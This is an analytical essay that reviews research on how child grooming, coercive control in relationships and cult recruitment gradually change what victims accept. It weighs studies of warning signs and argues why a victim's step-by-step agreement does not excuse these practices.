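# Grooming, Coercive Control and Cult Recruitment: How People's Values Are Changed by Small Steps, and Why Their Agreement Does Not Excuse It

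## What are grooming, coercive control and cult recruitment, and what do they share?

Grooming, coercive control and cult recruitment are ways for a person or group to gain power over someone gradually. The first happens between an adult and a child, the second between partners, and the third between an organisation and a new member. In all three, the person being controlled often goes along with much of what happens, one step at a time, and ends up in a situation they would have refused if asked at the start. Anyone who condemns these practices therefore has to explain why they are wrong even when the person kept agreeing.

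### The three patterns

In child protection, grooming means building a relationship with a child, in person or online, to make sexual contact with that child easier. Greijer and Deook (2025) give roughly that definition in *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation*, whose text was approved by a working group that included UNICEF, Interpol and Save the Children. Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic (2021), in *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming*, include deception in their definition. They add that abusers often win over parents and institutions as well as the child, and may continue grooming after the abuse to keep the child from telling. Almost any single act could pass for kindness. Suppose a coach gives one ten-year-old presents and takes her on outings without the rest of the team. They share a small secret, then bigger ones, and she gradually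 stops talking to her parents about him. *The Real Red Flags of Grooming*, from the National Children's Alliance, lists all of these as warning signs.

Coercive control is a continuing pattern of isolation, monitoring, rules, degradation and threat by which one partner or relative dominates another. Parliament made it a crime in England and Wales in 2015. The government's original guidance on the offence, *Controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance*, defines controlling behaviour as acts designed to make a person "subordinate and/or dependent" by cutting off support, exploiting their resources and taking away what they would need to escape. Here too a single act proves little, since partners often decide things for each other. *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and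 Wales, borrows a test from police guidance. In an abusive relationship, one partner's decisions can become rules, with consequences for breaking them. For example, a man asks his girlfriend to skip a night out because they have hardly seen each other that week, and she is happy to. A year later, though no single evening need have looked like the start of a pattern, she does not go out without asking, he keeps her bank card, and she messages him when she gets to work and again when she leaves.

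A high-demand group, which most people would call a cult, asks for extreme commitment and controls much of its members' lives. Recruitment is the process that leads from first contact to that commitment. *Unlearning Agency* (Metz, 2025), a philosophical paper on the damage such groups do, uses a working description from sociology that lists a closed hierarchy, a charismatic leader, a transcendent belief system, high commitment from most members and some means of enforcing the rules. The beliefs need not be religious. In *How totalism works*, Alexandra Stein describes joining The Organization, a small, secretive Marxist-Leninist group in Minneapolis, because she wanted to work for social justice, which the group gave as its goal. She ended up running factory lathes, baking bread and writing business software, while a leader whose identity the group kept from her decided what she wore, when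 she could marry and whether she could have children.

### Three kinds of yes

People say "she agreed to it" in all these cases, and the phrase covers several different things.

Momentary assent is saying yes to a single step, or not objecting to it, when it happens. An onlooker could record it. Valid consent is agreement that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it, as a patient's consent makes a surgeon's cut treatment rather than assault. Whether agreement is valid depends on who gives it, what they know and what happens to them if they refuse. Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of a desire, a value or a way of life. It can come years later, and nobody has to ask for it.

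Someone can have some of these without the others even when nobody has done anything wrong. A person who takes a dull job for the pay assents and validly consents, but may not want to be the sort of person who does that job. In grooming, coercive control and cult recruitment, the separation is much sharper, and it differs from one pattern to another.

A ten-year-old who promises to keep her coach's secret has assented, but she has not validly consented to anything, least of all to abuse. Greijer and Doek state the legal principle that no child should ever be able to consent to their own exploitation or abuse, and that states should treat any presumed consent as void. This applies to everyone under 18, including teenagers above the age of sexual consent. Winters and colleagues reject definitions of grooming in which the groomer obtains the child's compliance or permission, because such words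 suggest voluntary participation and shift blame to the victim. Greijer and Doek note that victims groomed online often feel they contributed to what happened because they agreed to some early request, mistaking their assent to one step for consent to everything that followed.

The woman who messages her partner from work may agree to a great deal. The CPS warns that police and prosecutors can overlook coercive control because the victim seems to be colluding or consenting, and it suggests seeing this as her way of coping or of reducing the risk to herself and her children. She may agree because refusing would have worse consequences, without approving of anything she agrees to.

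In a high-demand group, by contrast, endorsement can be fervent. Metz describes members who take on the group's preferences and then come to want not to have separate preferences in future. One former member he quotes recalls, "I welcomed the brainwashing." Endorsement alone cannot clear a group, because its defence would then be strongest for the members it had changed the most. Such approval may still count for something, since people who convert, emigrate or become parents also end up approving of a life that the change itself taught them to value.

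### The common sequence

The process usually begins with someone who is open to an approach. Winters and colleagues describe abusers who look for a child with emotional or family vulnerabilities. Adults may be open for ordinary reasons, such as wanting a partner or, in Stein's case, wanting justice for the poor. Metz stresses that cult recruits are not necessarily gullible and that millions of intelligent, educated people have joined such groups. The abuser or group then offers warmth, through attention, gifts, or a sense of being special or of having found one's people. Much of this is pleasant and some of it may be sincere, but it also gives the person something to lose.

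The changes that follow are small, each close to the last. One former member quoted by Metz says the group asks you to "betray yourself so gradually that you never notice". There is some evidence that the size of the steps matters. Metz reports that people leave when a group raises the pressure too quickly. Stein describes the case of Marina Ortiz, who belonged to the Newman Tendency, a New York political group that drew people in through therapy. Ortiz finally left when the leadership told her to put her child into foster care. Stein's explanation is that a demand can be too extreme for a follower whom the group has not adequately prepared. Cases like this are about as close as anyone gets to testing the claim that people would have refused the end point if someone had offered it at the start. They are a selective sample, because the accounts come from people who left.

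As the small steps continue, the person also loses other sources of judgement and comfort. Isolation cuts them off from people and information they could use to check what is happening. The CPS lists separation from friends and family first among its controlling behaviours. Stein describes a "triple isolation" in closed groups: members lose touch with outsiders, with one another (since real friendship competes with loyalty to the leader) and with their own inner conversation, where doubts might form. Dependency follows closely. Once affection, money or reassurance comes from only one source, the person risks losing it by refusing that source. The longer they stay, the more they would lose by leaving, so a step that would have been easy to decline in the first month may be very hard to decline in the third year.

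These patterns end in something the person did not choose and typically did not foresee. The person responsible may not always have foreseen it either, although the word "grooming" suggests that they did. Winters and colleagues decline to define grooming as a fully conscious process, because research has not shown that every offender plans it, and some may not recognise their own motive until late. The UK government's *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), the current guidance on the offence, describes an intentional pattern, but the law requires only that the perpetrator knew or ought to have known that the behaviour would have a serious effect. The same guidance adds that abuse may build gradually or start quickly and intensely. So these patterns typically have a hidden outcome and develop slowly, but neither feature is universal.

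### One process or several?

Stein makes the broadest claim that these practices share one process. In a passage from her book on cults and totalitarian systems, quoted by Metz, she lists scholars' terms for what others call brainwashing, including thought reform (Robert Jay Lifton), coercive persuasion (Edgar Schein) and coercive control (Evan Stark's term for domination by a partner). She calls them all "variants of the same essential process". That process alternates love and fear in an isolating environment until the follower clings to the person causing the fear and can no longer think clearly about the relationship. In her own essay, she says the same thing happens in domestic violence and human trafficking. She bases the claim on attachment theory (the study of how people seek safety in others), interviews with former members and her own years in The Organization. She argues from similarity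 and does not measure cults and abusive couples on a common scale.

The list in that passage leaves out child grooming, but research on grooming supplies the link. In *A Self-Regulation Model of Sexual Grooming* (2017), the forensic psychologist Ian Elliott argues that his model should apply to other kinds of crime, partly because it does not require a sexual motive. The philosopher Lauren Leydon-Hardy took this up. In a podcast interview, the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Predatory Grooming and Epistemology with Lauren Leydon-Hardy* (2023), she treats grooming as preparation for any kind of exploitation of adults or children, whether sexual, financial or political. One of her examples is a care worker who keeps an elderly client from relatives by telling the relatives that the client is too unwell for visitors. On her account, the aim is the target's own complicity or participation. In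 *Predatory Grooming and Epistemic Infringement* (2021), Leydon-Hardy calls the resulting damage to a person's ability to know and judge "epistemic infringement", and she has since extended that idea to propaganda aimed at whole groups.

So the case for a single process combines two separate links, one from cults to abusive partners and one from child grooming to exploitation in general. Leydon-Hardy acknowledges that a model covering so many goals and targets has to be very abstract. This lets it fit more cases but makes it less informative about each.

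There are good reasons to distinguish the three, and the most serious concerns children. Sexually abusing a child is wrong whether or not grooming came first, and a child's agreement can never make it permissible. Moving in with a partner or joining a commune is permissible by default, so a critic has to show that something was wrong with how it came about. Treating these cases alike could lead us to treat competent adults as children. It would be worse to judge child abuse by the standard we use for adults' choices, because that would make it seem wrong only because of how the child's agreement was obtained, as though better-informed agreement could have made it acceptable.

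Another difficulty is that some adults sincerely join strange religions. Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, observe that a disproportionate share of the research on conversion has gone into the claim that joining certain "cults" is essentially involuntary. Metz reports a similar complaint from the religion scholar Benjamin Zeller, who reads even Heaven's Gate, a group in which 39 members killed themselves together, as an expression of genuine religious belief. Metz grants that the beliefs may be sincere but replies that the harm lies in how members acquired them. A nun who vows obedience can still judge her convent's plans for herself, whereas some members of Heaven's Gate had lost that ability. Metz's reply seems right to me in principle, but it makes the verdict depend on each person's history, which may well differ between members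 of the same group.

Threats also complicate the comparison. The CPS list of controlling behaviours includes threats to kill, to harm a child and to publish private information. A threat works only if the victim understands it, whereas the groomer Leydon-Hardy describes wants the target not to notice what is happening. Open fear distinguishes coercive control from grooming more than from cults, where Stein thinks fear is essential. But according to UK government guidance, coercive control can take place without violence or threats of violence, so open fear does not always distinguish it from grooming.

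Despite these objections, the three can still be compared as sequences, because early warmth, small steps, isolation and increasing difficulty in leaving appear often enough in all of them. Whether these features also explain why each is wrong is a separate question, and when the victims are children, the features are at most part of the explanation.

### Disputed words

Even people who warn against cults are uneasy about the word "cult". Rosedale and Langone (2015), then president and executive director of the International Cultic Studies Association, wrote that they had never felt completely comfortable with it but knew no better term for their purposes. An article in the association's magazine, ICSA Today, defended keeping it because no other term has held the public's interest. One problem is that some definitions make cults unethical by definition. The psychiatrist Louis Jolyon West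 and Langone included "unethically manipulative techniques" in theirs, which Thompson and Doherty (2025) called "old and deeply problematic" in a submission to the parliament of Victoria, Australia. That wording leaves no room to ask whether a particular cult manipulates its members. Another article in ICSA Today avoids the problem by placing cults at the high-control end of a spectrum and adding that they are at risk of abusing members "but do not necessarily do so".

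Calling a group a "cult" can also stop people from listening to it. The Conversation's *What is a cult* cites the religion scholars James Tabor and Eugene Gallagher, who argue that the 1993 siege at Waco, Texas, ended in disaster partly because the FBI ignored the Bible-based beliefs of the group inside. Many scholars prefer the term "new religious movement", but it leaves out political groups. According to Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple's *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?*, some of these scholars' opponents now use that term for benign groups and keep "cult" for malignant ones.

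The same camps disagree about "brainwashing". Singer, in *The process of brainwashing*, treats brainwashing, thought reform, coercive persuasion and mind control as names for one real process. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, replies that an allegation of mind control is an interpretation of the facts that depends on the interpreter's assumptions. Critics also call the reasoning circular, because observers infer brainwashing from how odd the beliefs are, then cite brainwashing to explain why anyone holds them. Metz takes the middle position that such techniques can keep long-standing members in a group but do not seem to create converts.

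"High-demand group" is not a perfectly neutral alternative to "cult". *A Cult by Any Other Name* traces the term to Dean Kelley's 1972 book on why conservative churches were growing, and finds that by 1979 the anticult movement had adopted it as a more persuasive substitute for "cult". But it describes something an observer can check, how much a group asks of its members, and leaves open whether the group wrongs them. This report therefore leaves "cult" and "brainwashing" to the writers who use them. "Grooming", without a qualifier, means the grooming of a child for sexual abuse. "Stepwise influence" means changing what a person accepts or values through a series of small moves. The term implies no judgment, since a patient piano teacher does this too.

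## How does the grooming of a child proceed, and how does it differ from ordinary kindness?

A good piano teacher praises a child, finds out what she enjoys, rewards her when she does well and spends an hour a week alone with her. An adult who is grooming her may do all of that. In *Sexual grooming of children*, a review of the research at the time, Craven, Brown and Gilchrist (2006) wrote that "the only difference may be the motivation underlying the behaviour". Nobody can observe a motive, so if this were true of the whole process, people could recognise grooming only in hindsight. Later research suggests that the claim is roughly true of many single steps but false of the process as a whole, although most people find it hard to tell grooming from ordinary kindness.

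### Five stages

Several recent studies measure grooming with the Sexual Grooming Model, which Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020) asked a panel of experts to assess in *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*. The model covers only in-person grooming and has five stages. Abusers select a child, often one who is lonely, lacks confidence or has little adult supervision. They gain access to the child and find ways to be alone with them. They build trust through attention, affection, favours and a good reputation. They gradually get the child used to sexual talk and physical contact. After the abuse, they try to keep the child silent and available, for example by demanding secrecy or making the child feel responsible.

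To identify the behaviours in each stage, the researchers read 51 articles and books and listed 77 behaviours described in them as grooming. They then asked the people who had written these works to rate the relevance of each behaviour from 1 to 4. Eighteen replied, about 41% of those the researchers could reach. The model kept the 42 behaviours that at least 14 of the 18 rated 3 or 4. The five stages also passed, with 16 or 17 votes each.

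Only three of the 18 experts thought physical force was relevant to grooming, and only two thought being mean to the child was. All 18 voted for affection and attention, but harmless adults also give children both every day. A high score therefore means that experts associate a behaviour with grooming, but not that the behaviour helps distinguish abusers from harmless adults.

Winters and colleagues established what they call content validity, meaning that specialists agree on what a concept covers. They concede that their method was weak in one respect, because they asked the experts to rate items drawn from the field's own literature but not to propose others. They point out, fairly, that the panel rejected almost half the list. But the model is still a summary of expert opinion, and only evidence from actual cases can show whether abusers behave this way. The researchers also warn against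 treating the stages as a fixed sequence. An abuser may skip a stage, work on two at once or go back to building trust when a child resists. A parent, for instance, already has access to the child.

### The adults around the child

Abusers often deceive parents, teachers and neighbours as well. Craven and colleagues cite a figure that eight in ten victims know their abuser, and an abuser whom the family knows has other adults to reassure. These abusers are often charming and unusually helpful, and they may be well established in the community long before any abuse begins. Craven and colleagues explain some parents' silence by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with one's actions. A mother who has accepted a neighbour's help for a year and has him to dinner will find it easier to dismiss a doubt about him than to live with it. If the child speaks up, the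 community may believe the adult.

Abusers can deceive organisations in the same way. In their paper on definitions, Winters and colleagues describe people who seek jobs or volunteer posts that bring them into contact with children, which can spare them from having to win over each family. An abuser within the family already has trust and access. Craven and colleagues report that such abusers often isolate the child from the other parent, and sometimes isolate that parent from friends who might have listened to concerns. None of this happens in every case, and Winters and colleagues criticise an earlier definition that seemed to require it.

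### A process that responds to the child

Ian Elliott's *A Self-Regulation Model of Sexual Grooming* replaces most of the sequence with a feedback loop. Elliott compares a person pursuing a goal to a thermostat, which checks the room's temperature against a set level, turns the heating on or off and checks again. In this model, an abuser compares the child's reactions with what the abuser wants, adjusts their own behaviour and checks again.

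In the first of Elliott's two phases, the abuser regulates four things while watching how the child reacts. Rapport is the closeness of the relationship. Incentives include gifts and approval but also threats. Disinhibition means weakening the child's ability to respond clearly, and security means guarding against discovery. Abusers rely on these to different degrees and in no set order. In the second phase, the abuser gradually introduces sexual content, still watching how the child reacts.

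Elliott built the model by combining three earlier ones and collected no new data, so its merit lies in what it explains. Grooming can take minutes or years, and some cases involve threats while others involve only affection. A fixed list of stages does not easily explain that variety, but we would expect it if the process depends on how each child reacts. If the model is right, a few quiet weeks are also poor evidence that a parent's earlier worry was mistaken, because an abuser can retreat into friendliness when a child pulls away.

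Elliott treats grooming as preparation for abuse, so the process starts at first contact and ends when the abuse begins. Winters and colleagues also include how the abuser chooses the child beforehand and keeps the child silent afterwards. They object that Elliott's model is hard to understand and apply, which is a problem if parents are to use it.

Feedback and rapport also occur in relationships that aren't abusive, though. Elliott bases his account of rapport on research into how people in general come to feel close. They pay attention to each other, are friendly, and in time become comfortable together. The piano teacher also watches how the child is reacting and adjusts. Elliott's definition distinguishes grooming by its unlawful or exploitative goal, which brings back the problem of the hidden motive.

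### Comparing abusers with other adults

One way round the problem is to ask people what the adults in their childhood did. In *Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors*, Jeglic, Winters and Johnson (2023) surveyed 913 adults in the United States online about the 42 behaviours. The 411 who had been sexually abused before the age of 18 answered about the person who abused them. The other 502 answered about a man they had known well as children. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 502 to think of a relative, a non-relative such as a family friend, or a community figure such as a teacher, coach or religious leader, and to pick the one they had had the most contact with.

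| What the adult did | Survivors of abuse | Comparison group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was charming, nice or likeable | 72% | 75% | 0.9 |
| Gave rewards or privileges | 24% | 19% | 1.4 |
| Gave compliments | 51% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Gave the child attention | 58% | 30% | 3.2 |
| Did things alone with the child | 59% | 29% | 3.4 |
| Used inappropriate sexual language | 36% | 9% | 5.7 |
| Separated the child from friends and family | 29% | 2% | 19.5 |
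| Told the child not to tell anyone | 44% | 2% | 46.5 |
| Made false statements about which touch is morally acceptable | 27% | 1% | 56.7 |

The adult's likeability did not distinguish the groups, and the small difference in rewards could easily be chance. Attention and time alone were about twice as common among survivors, which is a real difference, but many harmless adults did the same. The groups differed widely in how often the adult separated the child from other people, demanded secrecy, and misled the child about right and wrong. They also differed clearly in behaviour that brought sex or the adult's body into the relationship.

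The odds ratios in the last column are easy to misread. For example, 29% of survivors reported being separated from friends and family, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The odds were therefore 29 to 71 (about 0.41) among survivors and 2 to 98 (about 0.02) in the comparison group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of roughly 20, or 19.5 from the unrounded figures, but the behaviour was only about fourteen times as common among survivors. Jeglic and colleagues write that it was "20 times more likely" in cases of abuse and describe their other odds ratios in the same way, which overstates the differences.

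Two bigger reasons for caution are that everyone was remembering childhood, sometimes decades later, and that the two groups were asked different questions. For example, the survey asked survivors which behaviours their abuser "may have done to develop trust", but asked the others how the adult had come to be trusted. Wording like this encourages survivors to see an ordinary gift as a tactic, which could have inflated some of the differences between the groups. It also makes the small gap in rewards more striking, because survivors were encouraged to report rewards.

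Demands for silence and false moral claims are also hard to compare between the groups, because both belong to the model's final stage, after the abuse. The comparison group had not been abused, so the survey asked them what the adult did "after spending time with you". Jeglic and colleagues admit that some of these items make little sense in that setting, and they leave the whole stage out of their list of early warning signs. Separation from friends and family belongs to the stages before abuse, so it is a more useful warning sign for parents.

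Even a strong warning sign does not prove abuse, because most adults who spend time with children do not abuse them. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 1,000 such adults were abusers. At the survey's rates, about 3 of those 10 would separate the child from friends and family, and so would about 21 of the other 990. Roughly one in eight of the adults who showed the sign would then be an abuser, which is reason to take the sign seriously but far from enough to condemn anyone on it alone. The absence of the sign should not reassure anyone much either, because seven in ten survivors did not report it.

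Survivors also reported more of the 42 behaviours, about 14 on average against about 7 in the comparison group. People often say that nearly all child sexual abuse involves grooming. The evidence includes an earlier survey, cited by Jeglic and colleagues, in which 99% of survivors reported at least one of the 42 behaviours. By that standard, the average harmless uncle or coach would also count as a groomer. Older research used different criteria and found less grooming. Craven and colleagues report a study of 97 imprisoned offenders that classed 45% as using grooming, and they think this too low because abusers who groom are harder to catch. Survivors' experiences also vary. A summary on Elizabeth Jeglic's website mentions a few who reported none of the behaviours and some who reported as many as 36.

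Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor suggested in 2020 that a behaviour's severity, frequency or combination with others might be a warning sign. The 2023 survey supports looking at severity and at the number of different behaviours, though some of the behaviours counted happened after the abuse. It did not test how often an adult repeated a behaviour, or which combinations matter most.

### Who the adult is to the child

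The same act can be normal from a grandmother and odd from a football coach. The clearest example in the 2023 survey is overnight stays and outings, which were reported by 15% of survivors, 18% of people who answered about a harmless relative, and only 6% of those who answered about a community figure (a teacher, coach or religious leader). Affection follows the same pattern, at 55% for survivors, 61% for relatives and 20% for community figures. Rewards were more common from harmless relatives (36%) than from abusers (24%), and rare from community figures (6%).

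These comparisons set all the survivors against one kind of harmless adult at a time, so they don't distinguish an abusive uncle from an abusive coach. A 2026 study by Jeglic, Winters and three co-authors surveyed 918 survivors and grouped them by their relationship to the abuser. It is listed in the National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography, *The Manipulation (Grooming) of Victims in Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Abuse within the family tended to start at a younger age, last longer and involve more instructions not to tell. Community figures used the most grooming behaviours, especially to gain access, isolate the child and build trust. Friends and romantic partners mostly abused adolescents and relied more on emotional closeness, while acquaintances did less overt grooming. Several core behaviours appeared in every group.

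This fits a long-standing view among investigators. In *The evolution of grooming*, a former FBI agent who began studying sex crimes in 1973 writes that an abuser's techniques depend most on the relationship with the child. *Prevalence and pattern of child sexual abuse among secondary adolescents*, a survey in the Nigerian city of Sokoto, offers some further support. It found grooming in 54% of cases. Relatives favoured gifts and special attention, while abusers in institutions used their authority.

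An abuser need not take a child anywhere unusual, so the common advice to watch for outings and overnight stays can miss abuse at school. Jeglic and Winters (2025) studied 24 survivors of abuse by educators. Most of the abuse happened on school property during the school day, and a third of the abusers were gym teachers or coaches. Two thirds of the survivors remembered a lot of attention, and two thirds remembered touch that seemed innocent. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much.

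Online contact fits the five stages less well. According to *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents*, a review of the research, some offenders build rapport gradually and others raise sex immediately. The relationship can also hide the danger from the child. In *Online-Initiated Contact and Child Sexual Abuse Severity*, a study of forensic cases, the child thought of the abuser as a friend or boyfriend in 81% of the cases that began online. *Get the Facts About Grooming*, from RAINN, the American organisation against sexual violence, reports that for some adolescents grooming felt like falling in love. Parents who worry only about strangers on the internet may therefore overlook an abuser their child sees as a friend or boyfriend.

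### Would anyone notice?

The people surveyed already knew the outcome, whereas parents have to judge an adult's behaviour while it is still going on. Experiments with written stories give some idea of how well people do this. Winters and Jeglic (2016), in *I Knew It All Along*, randomly assigned about 525 undergraduates to read one of six stories about an adult and a child. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers of stories that included grooming rated the chance that the adult was a child molester at about 30, compared with about 20 for readers of the other stories. Isolation and physical touch worried them most. Some readers were also told that the adult had gone on to abuse the child, and they greatly overestimated how likely they would have been to predict it. This hindsight bias helps explain why the public asks, after an arrest, how everybody could have missed it.

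In a follow-up study, *Stages of Sexual Grooming* (2016), Winters and Jeglic gave 393 undergraduates a one-page story about John, a teacher who coaches a boys' baseball team, and Robbie, who is eight. One version had no grooming, four had a single stage each, and one had all the stages that come before abuse. Readers rated John as equally likely to be a molester in every version.

With about 65 readers per version, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The 2023 survey also helps explain the failure. In the researchers' examples from their grooming stories, John pays Robbie special attention, buys gifts for some of the players and hugs some of them. Many harmless adults also behave in these warm, ambiguous ways, so the readers had some reason for their judgement. Reading a page about a stranger also differs from knowing a coach for a year, though a year of liking him might make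 them less suspicious.

Learning about grooming does not always help people identify it. *Identifying Grooming of Children for Sexual Abuse* (Bennett and O'Donohue, 2020) found that people who read about grooming on the internet were more likely to label harmless behaviour as grooming. Information seems more helpful for recognising which children are at risk. In a later study listed in the National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography (Spenard, Cash and Russell, 2026), participants who were told which characteristics put children at greater risk recognised those characteristics more often, especially in adolescents. A parent who knows that a lonely child needs more attention can give it without accusing anyone.

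Stereotypes also distort these judgements. In another 2026 experiment, Spenard and colleagues gave 145 people stories about men and women with children. Participants were more likely to judge an interaction inappropriate when the adult was a man, and less accurate at recognising grooming when the adult was a woman. The 2023 survey cannot correct this bias because its comparison group answered only about men. Jeglic and colleagues cite estimates that women commit up to 11.6% of child sexual abuse and that about a third of perpetrators are minors. Jeglic, Winters and Steedman (2024) asked 250 adults about harmful sexual behaviour by another minor, and nearly all remembered at least one grooming behaviour.

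### Does the hidden motive matter?

If an adult's motive is what turns kindness into grooming, gifts count as grooming only after the abuse comes to light, and then all of them do. The adult may not have planned the process or be clear about their own motive, and the affection can be real. Broome, Izura and Davies (2025) analysed 57 logs of online grooming conversations and concluded that the adults formed authentic social bonds with their victims. They do not explain in the abstract how they could tell an authentic bond from a convincing imitation. But if they are right, a parent who correctly judges that a man is fond of a child has learned very little about whether the child is safe.

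A definition of grooming probably has to include a purpose, because the word means preparing someone for something, but grooming can be recognised by what the adult does. An adult who asks a child to keep secrets from her parents, cuts her off from her friends or tells her that sexual touch is normal is doing something wrong whatever he feels about her, and a piano teacher never needs to do any of these things. Professionals seem to take a similar view. Metcalf and colleagues (2026) asked 99 psychologists and education professionals about behaviour in schools. They agreed that every behaviour that desensitised a child was a red flag or worth reporting to an administrator, but they agreed about only a little over a quarter of the behaviours that built a relationship.

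Treating all warmth as suspect would deprive children of relationships that can help them. Jeglic and colleagues cite an analysis of 70 youth mentoring programmes in which children with a mentor were more likely to do better at school and less likely to have behavioural and psychosocial problems. They want organisations to prohibit certain kinds of contact outside an employee's role, and families to discourage secrets throughout childhood. Rules like these apply to every adult, so nobody has to guess which adults have hidden motives, and they restrict a good coach very little.

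## How does coercive control develop in a relationship?

Rules like these do not work for couples, because partners normally spend time alone together, keep each other's secrets, share money and have opinions about each other's friends. The early steps of coercive control are therefore even harder to recognise than those of grooming. For a long time the police and the courts looked instead for assaults, which are easier to see.

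### A crime against liberty

Evan Stark, who had spent thirty years as an advocate, counsellor and forensic social worker, called abuse a "liberty crime" in his 2007 book *Coercive Control*. He meant a repeated course of conduct that takes away a person's autonomy, whether or not it injures them. On this view, a woman whose husband hits her in March and again in June is not free to leave in April and May either. People who think of abuse only as assaults miss this and wonder why she didn't leave.

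Stark divided the methods of coercive control into two groups, as Tolmie, Smith and Wilson explain in *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence* (2023). Isolation, deprivation, exploitation and the regulation of daily life work indirectly, by making the victim more dependent on the abuser. Violence and intimidation directly force her to comply and wear down her will to resist. The abuser may regulate how she dresses, cooks, cleans, looks after her children and has sex. The violence may be minor but frequent, so that the harm comes mostly from repetition. The abuser usually knows the victim better than anyone else does and learns by trial and error what works on her, much as the groomer in Elliott's model adjusts to a child's reactions. Any general list of tactics will therefore miss some of what matters in a particular home.

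In *Reconceiving Coercion-Based Criminal Defenses*, Galoob and Sheley (2022) cite the legal scholars Vanessa Bettinson and Charlotte Bishop, who argue that many crimes reduce a person's options, but domestic abuse also puts the remaining options under someone else's arbitrary control. For example, a woman may still go to work and visit her sister, but only as long as her partner allows it.

Stark wrote about men who control women, and thought expectations of women explained much of what these men regulate. Men also experience this kind of control from male partners. Maxwell, McAloney and colleagues (2025), in *Gay, Bisexual, and Other Men Who Have Sex with Men's Experiences*, surveyed 1,389 people in Scotland, Wales and Ireland, nearly all of them men. About 8% reported that in the past year a partner had told them whom they could see and where they could go. In separate interviews, all ten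 participants described coercive control, but the researchers had recruited them because they had experienced abuse, so the interviews can't show how common it is.

### When control looks like love

Women in several interview studies remember an ordinary romance that quickly became very intense. *Timelines of psychological, physical and sexual intimate partner violence*, a review of this research by McLindon, Kyei-Nimakoh and colleagues (2025), describes constant attention, pressure to move in together or marry early, and jealousy that the man presents as a sign of love. Each of these can have an innocent explanation. Suppose a man is unhappy that his new girlfriend still has lunch with an ex. She can see why, and she gives up the lunches because she cares more about him. If he later objects to her seeing colleagues, and then friends, each request resembles one she has already found reasonable.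 One survivor in a British study compared the change to "boiling water" that you don't notice.

Social expectations make people more likely to see controlling behaviour as innocent. Wilcock (2025), in *'It's just men taking an interest'*, draws on interviews with 20 women in a city in north-east England, recruited regardless of whether they had experienced abuse. She argues that ideas about men taking an interest and women wanting to please lead women to adapt their lives without recognising that they are being controlled. *How Does Barbe-Bleue Subjugate His Wives?*, a review of research on the coercion of women, also notes that persistence can be frightening and still seem romantic. Wilcock accepts that it is hard to tell where normal behaviour ends and control begins. Her explanation adds to that difficulty, because many couples with traditional roles are not abusive.

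Evidence about which early behaviours are most informative is limited. McLindon and colleagues describe a study by Charlot and others, who asked 147 people about more than 200 possible warning signs and used machine learning to find the ones that best predicted abuse. The seven selected included acting entitled, reacting badly when refused something, and resenting questions about how one treats one's partner, but not jealousy or haste. Because the study had more behaviours than people, some of the seven could be chance findings. Still, a man's reaction to "no" is plausibly a better guide than his warmth, because a devoted partner and a controlling one may be equally attentive until someone refuses them.

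### The order in which abuse appears

To find out which kinds of abuse come first, McLindon and colleagues surveyed 1,026 Australian women whose partner or ex-partner had abused them in the past five years. Of them, 815 chose to fill in a 15-point timeline of their most recent abusive relationship. Each woman dragged the behaviours and events that applied to her onto the timeline in the order they first appeared. The table gives some of the results. The standard deviation measures how far a typical answer lay from the average.

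| What happened | Average position (1–15) | Standard deviation | Women who placed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He or she isolated her | 4.65 | 3.0 | 58% |
| Controlled her daily life | 4.87 | 3.3 | 50% |
| Verbally abused her | 5.36 | 3.3 | 67% |
| They married or moved in together | 5.86 | 4.1 | 33% |
| Threatened her or others | 5.88 | 3.0 | 52% |
| Hit her or tried to | 6.03 | 3.4 | 38% |
| Used severe violence | 7.00 | 3.5 | 29% |
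| Forced her to have sex | 7.51 | 3.3 | 34% |
| She left or tried to | 8.38 | 3.4 | 46% |

On average, isolation and control came first, followed by physical violence and then forced sex. This fits Stark's account, in which indirect methods prepare the way for direct ones. Each average is based on hundreds of answers, so the overall order is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the average order is a poor guide to any one relationship. Isolation and being hit are only 1.4 positions apart, while answers typically varied by about three positions in either direction. If a woman's placement of one had nothing to do with her placement of the other, isolation would come before being hit in only about six relationships in ten. The true share may well be higher, since the same woman placed both, but we can't tell from the averages alone. The averages also come from different groups of women, because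 a woman whose partner never hit her isn't included in the average for being hit. On average, women with children placed moving in together before being hit (5.51 against 5.90), while women without children placed it after (6.82 against 6.29).

The positions are not dates, so two neighbouring points could be a week or five years apart. The women also recalled events knowing how they had turned out, and the instructions asked them to think of the first sign that something was wrong. A partner's complaint about a friend that seemed trivial at the time may look like isolation in hindsight.

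The biggest limitation is that every woman in the survey had experienced abuse. New couples often see less of their friends, and without a comparison group of non-abusive relationships, the study could not show how often that leads to nothing worse. Its results describe the average order of events among survivors and can't be used to predict how likely a man who dislikes his partner's friends is to become violent.

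McLindon and colleagues also conclude that psychological abuse had nearly always begun before any physical or sexual abuse, because only 26 women placed physical or sexual abuse on the timeline without psychological abuse. That figure shows that the kinds of abuse occur together, but not which came first. A more secure finding is that 251 women, or 31%, placed only psychological abuse on the timeline, so anyone who waits for violence before calling a relationship abusive would overlook them.

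### Losing oneself slowly

For *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself*, Kassing and Collins (2025) collected written accounts from 15 Australian women in an online survivors' group. One woman, Sophia, stopped arranging to see her friends because it was too tiring to keep justifying why she liked them. Kiera's partner would borrow her car just before she had to leave for work and be gone for hours, and she lost more than one job for being late. Ashley had to walk at a set angle behind her partner, who sometimes checked that she was there. She wrote that "these little things all add up" until you lose your independence and your desire to make choices.

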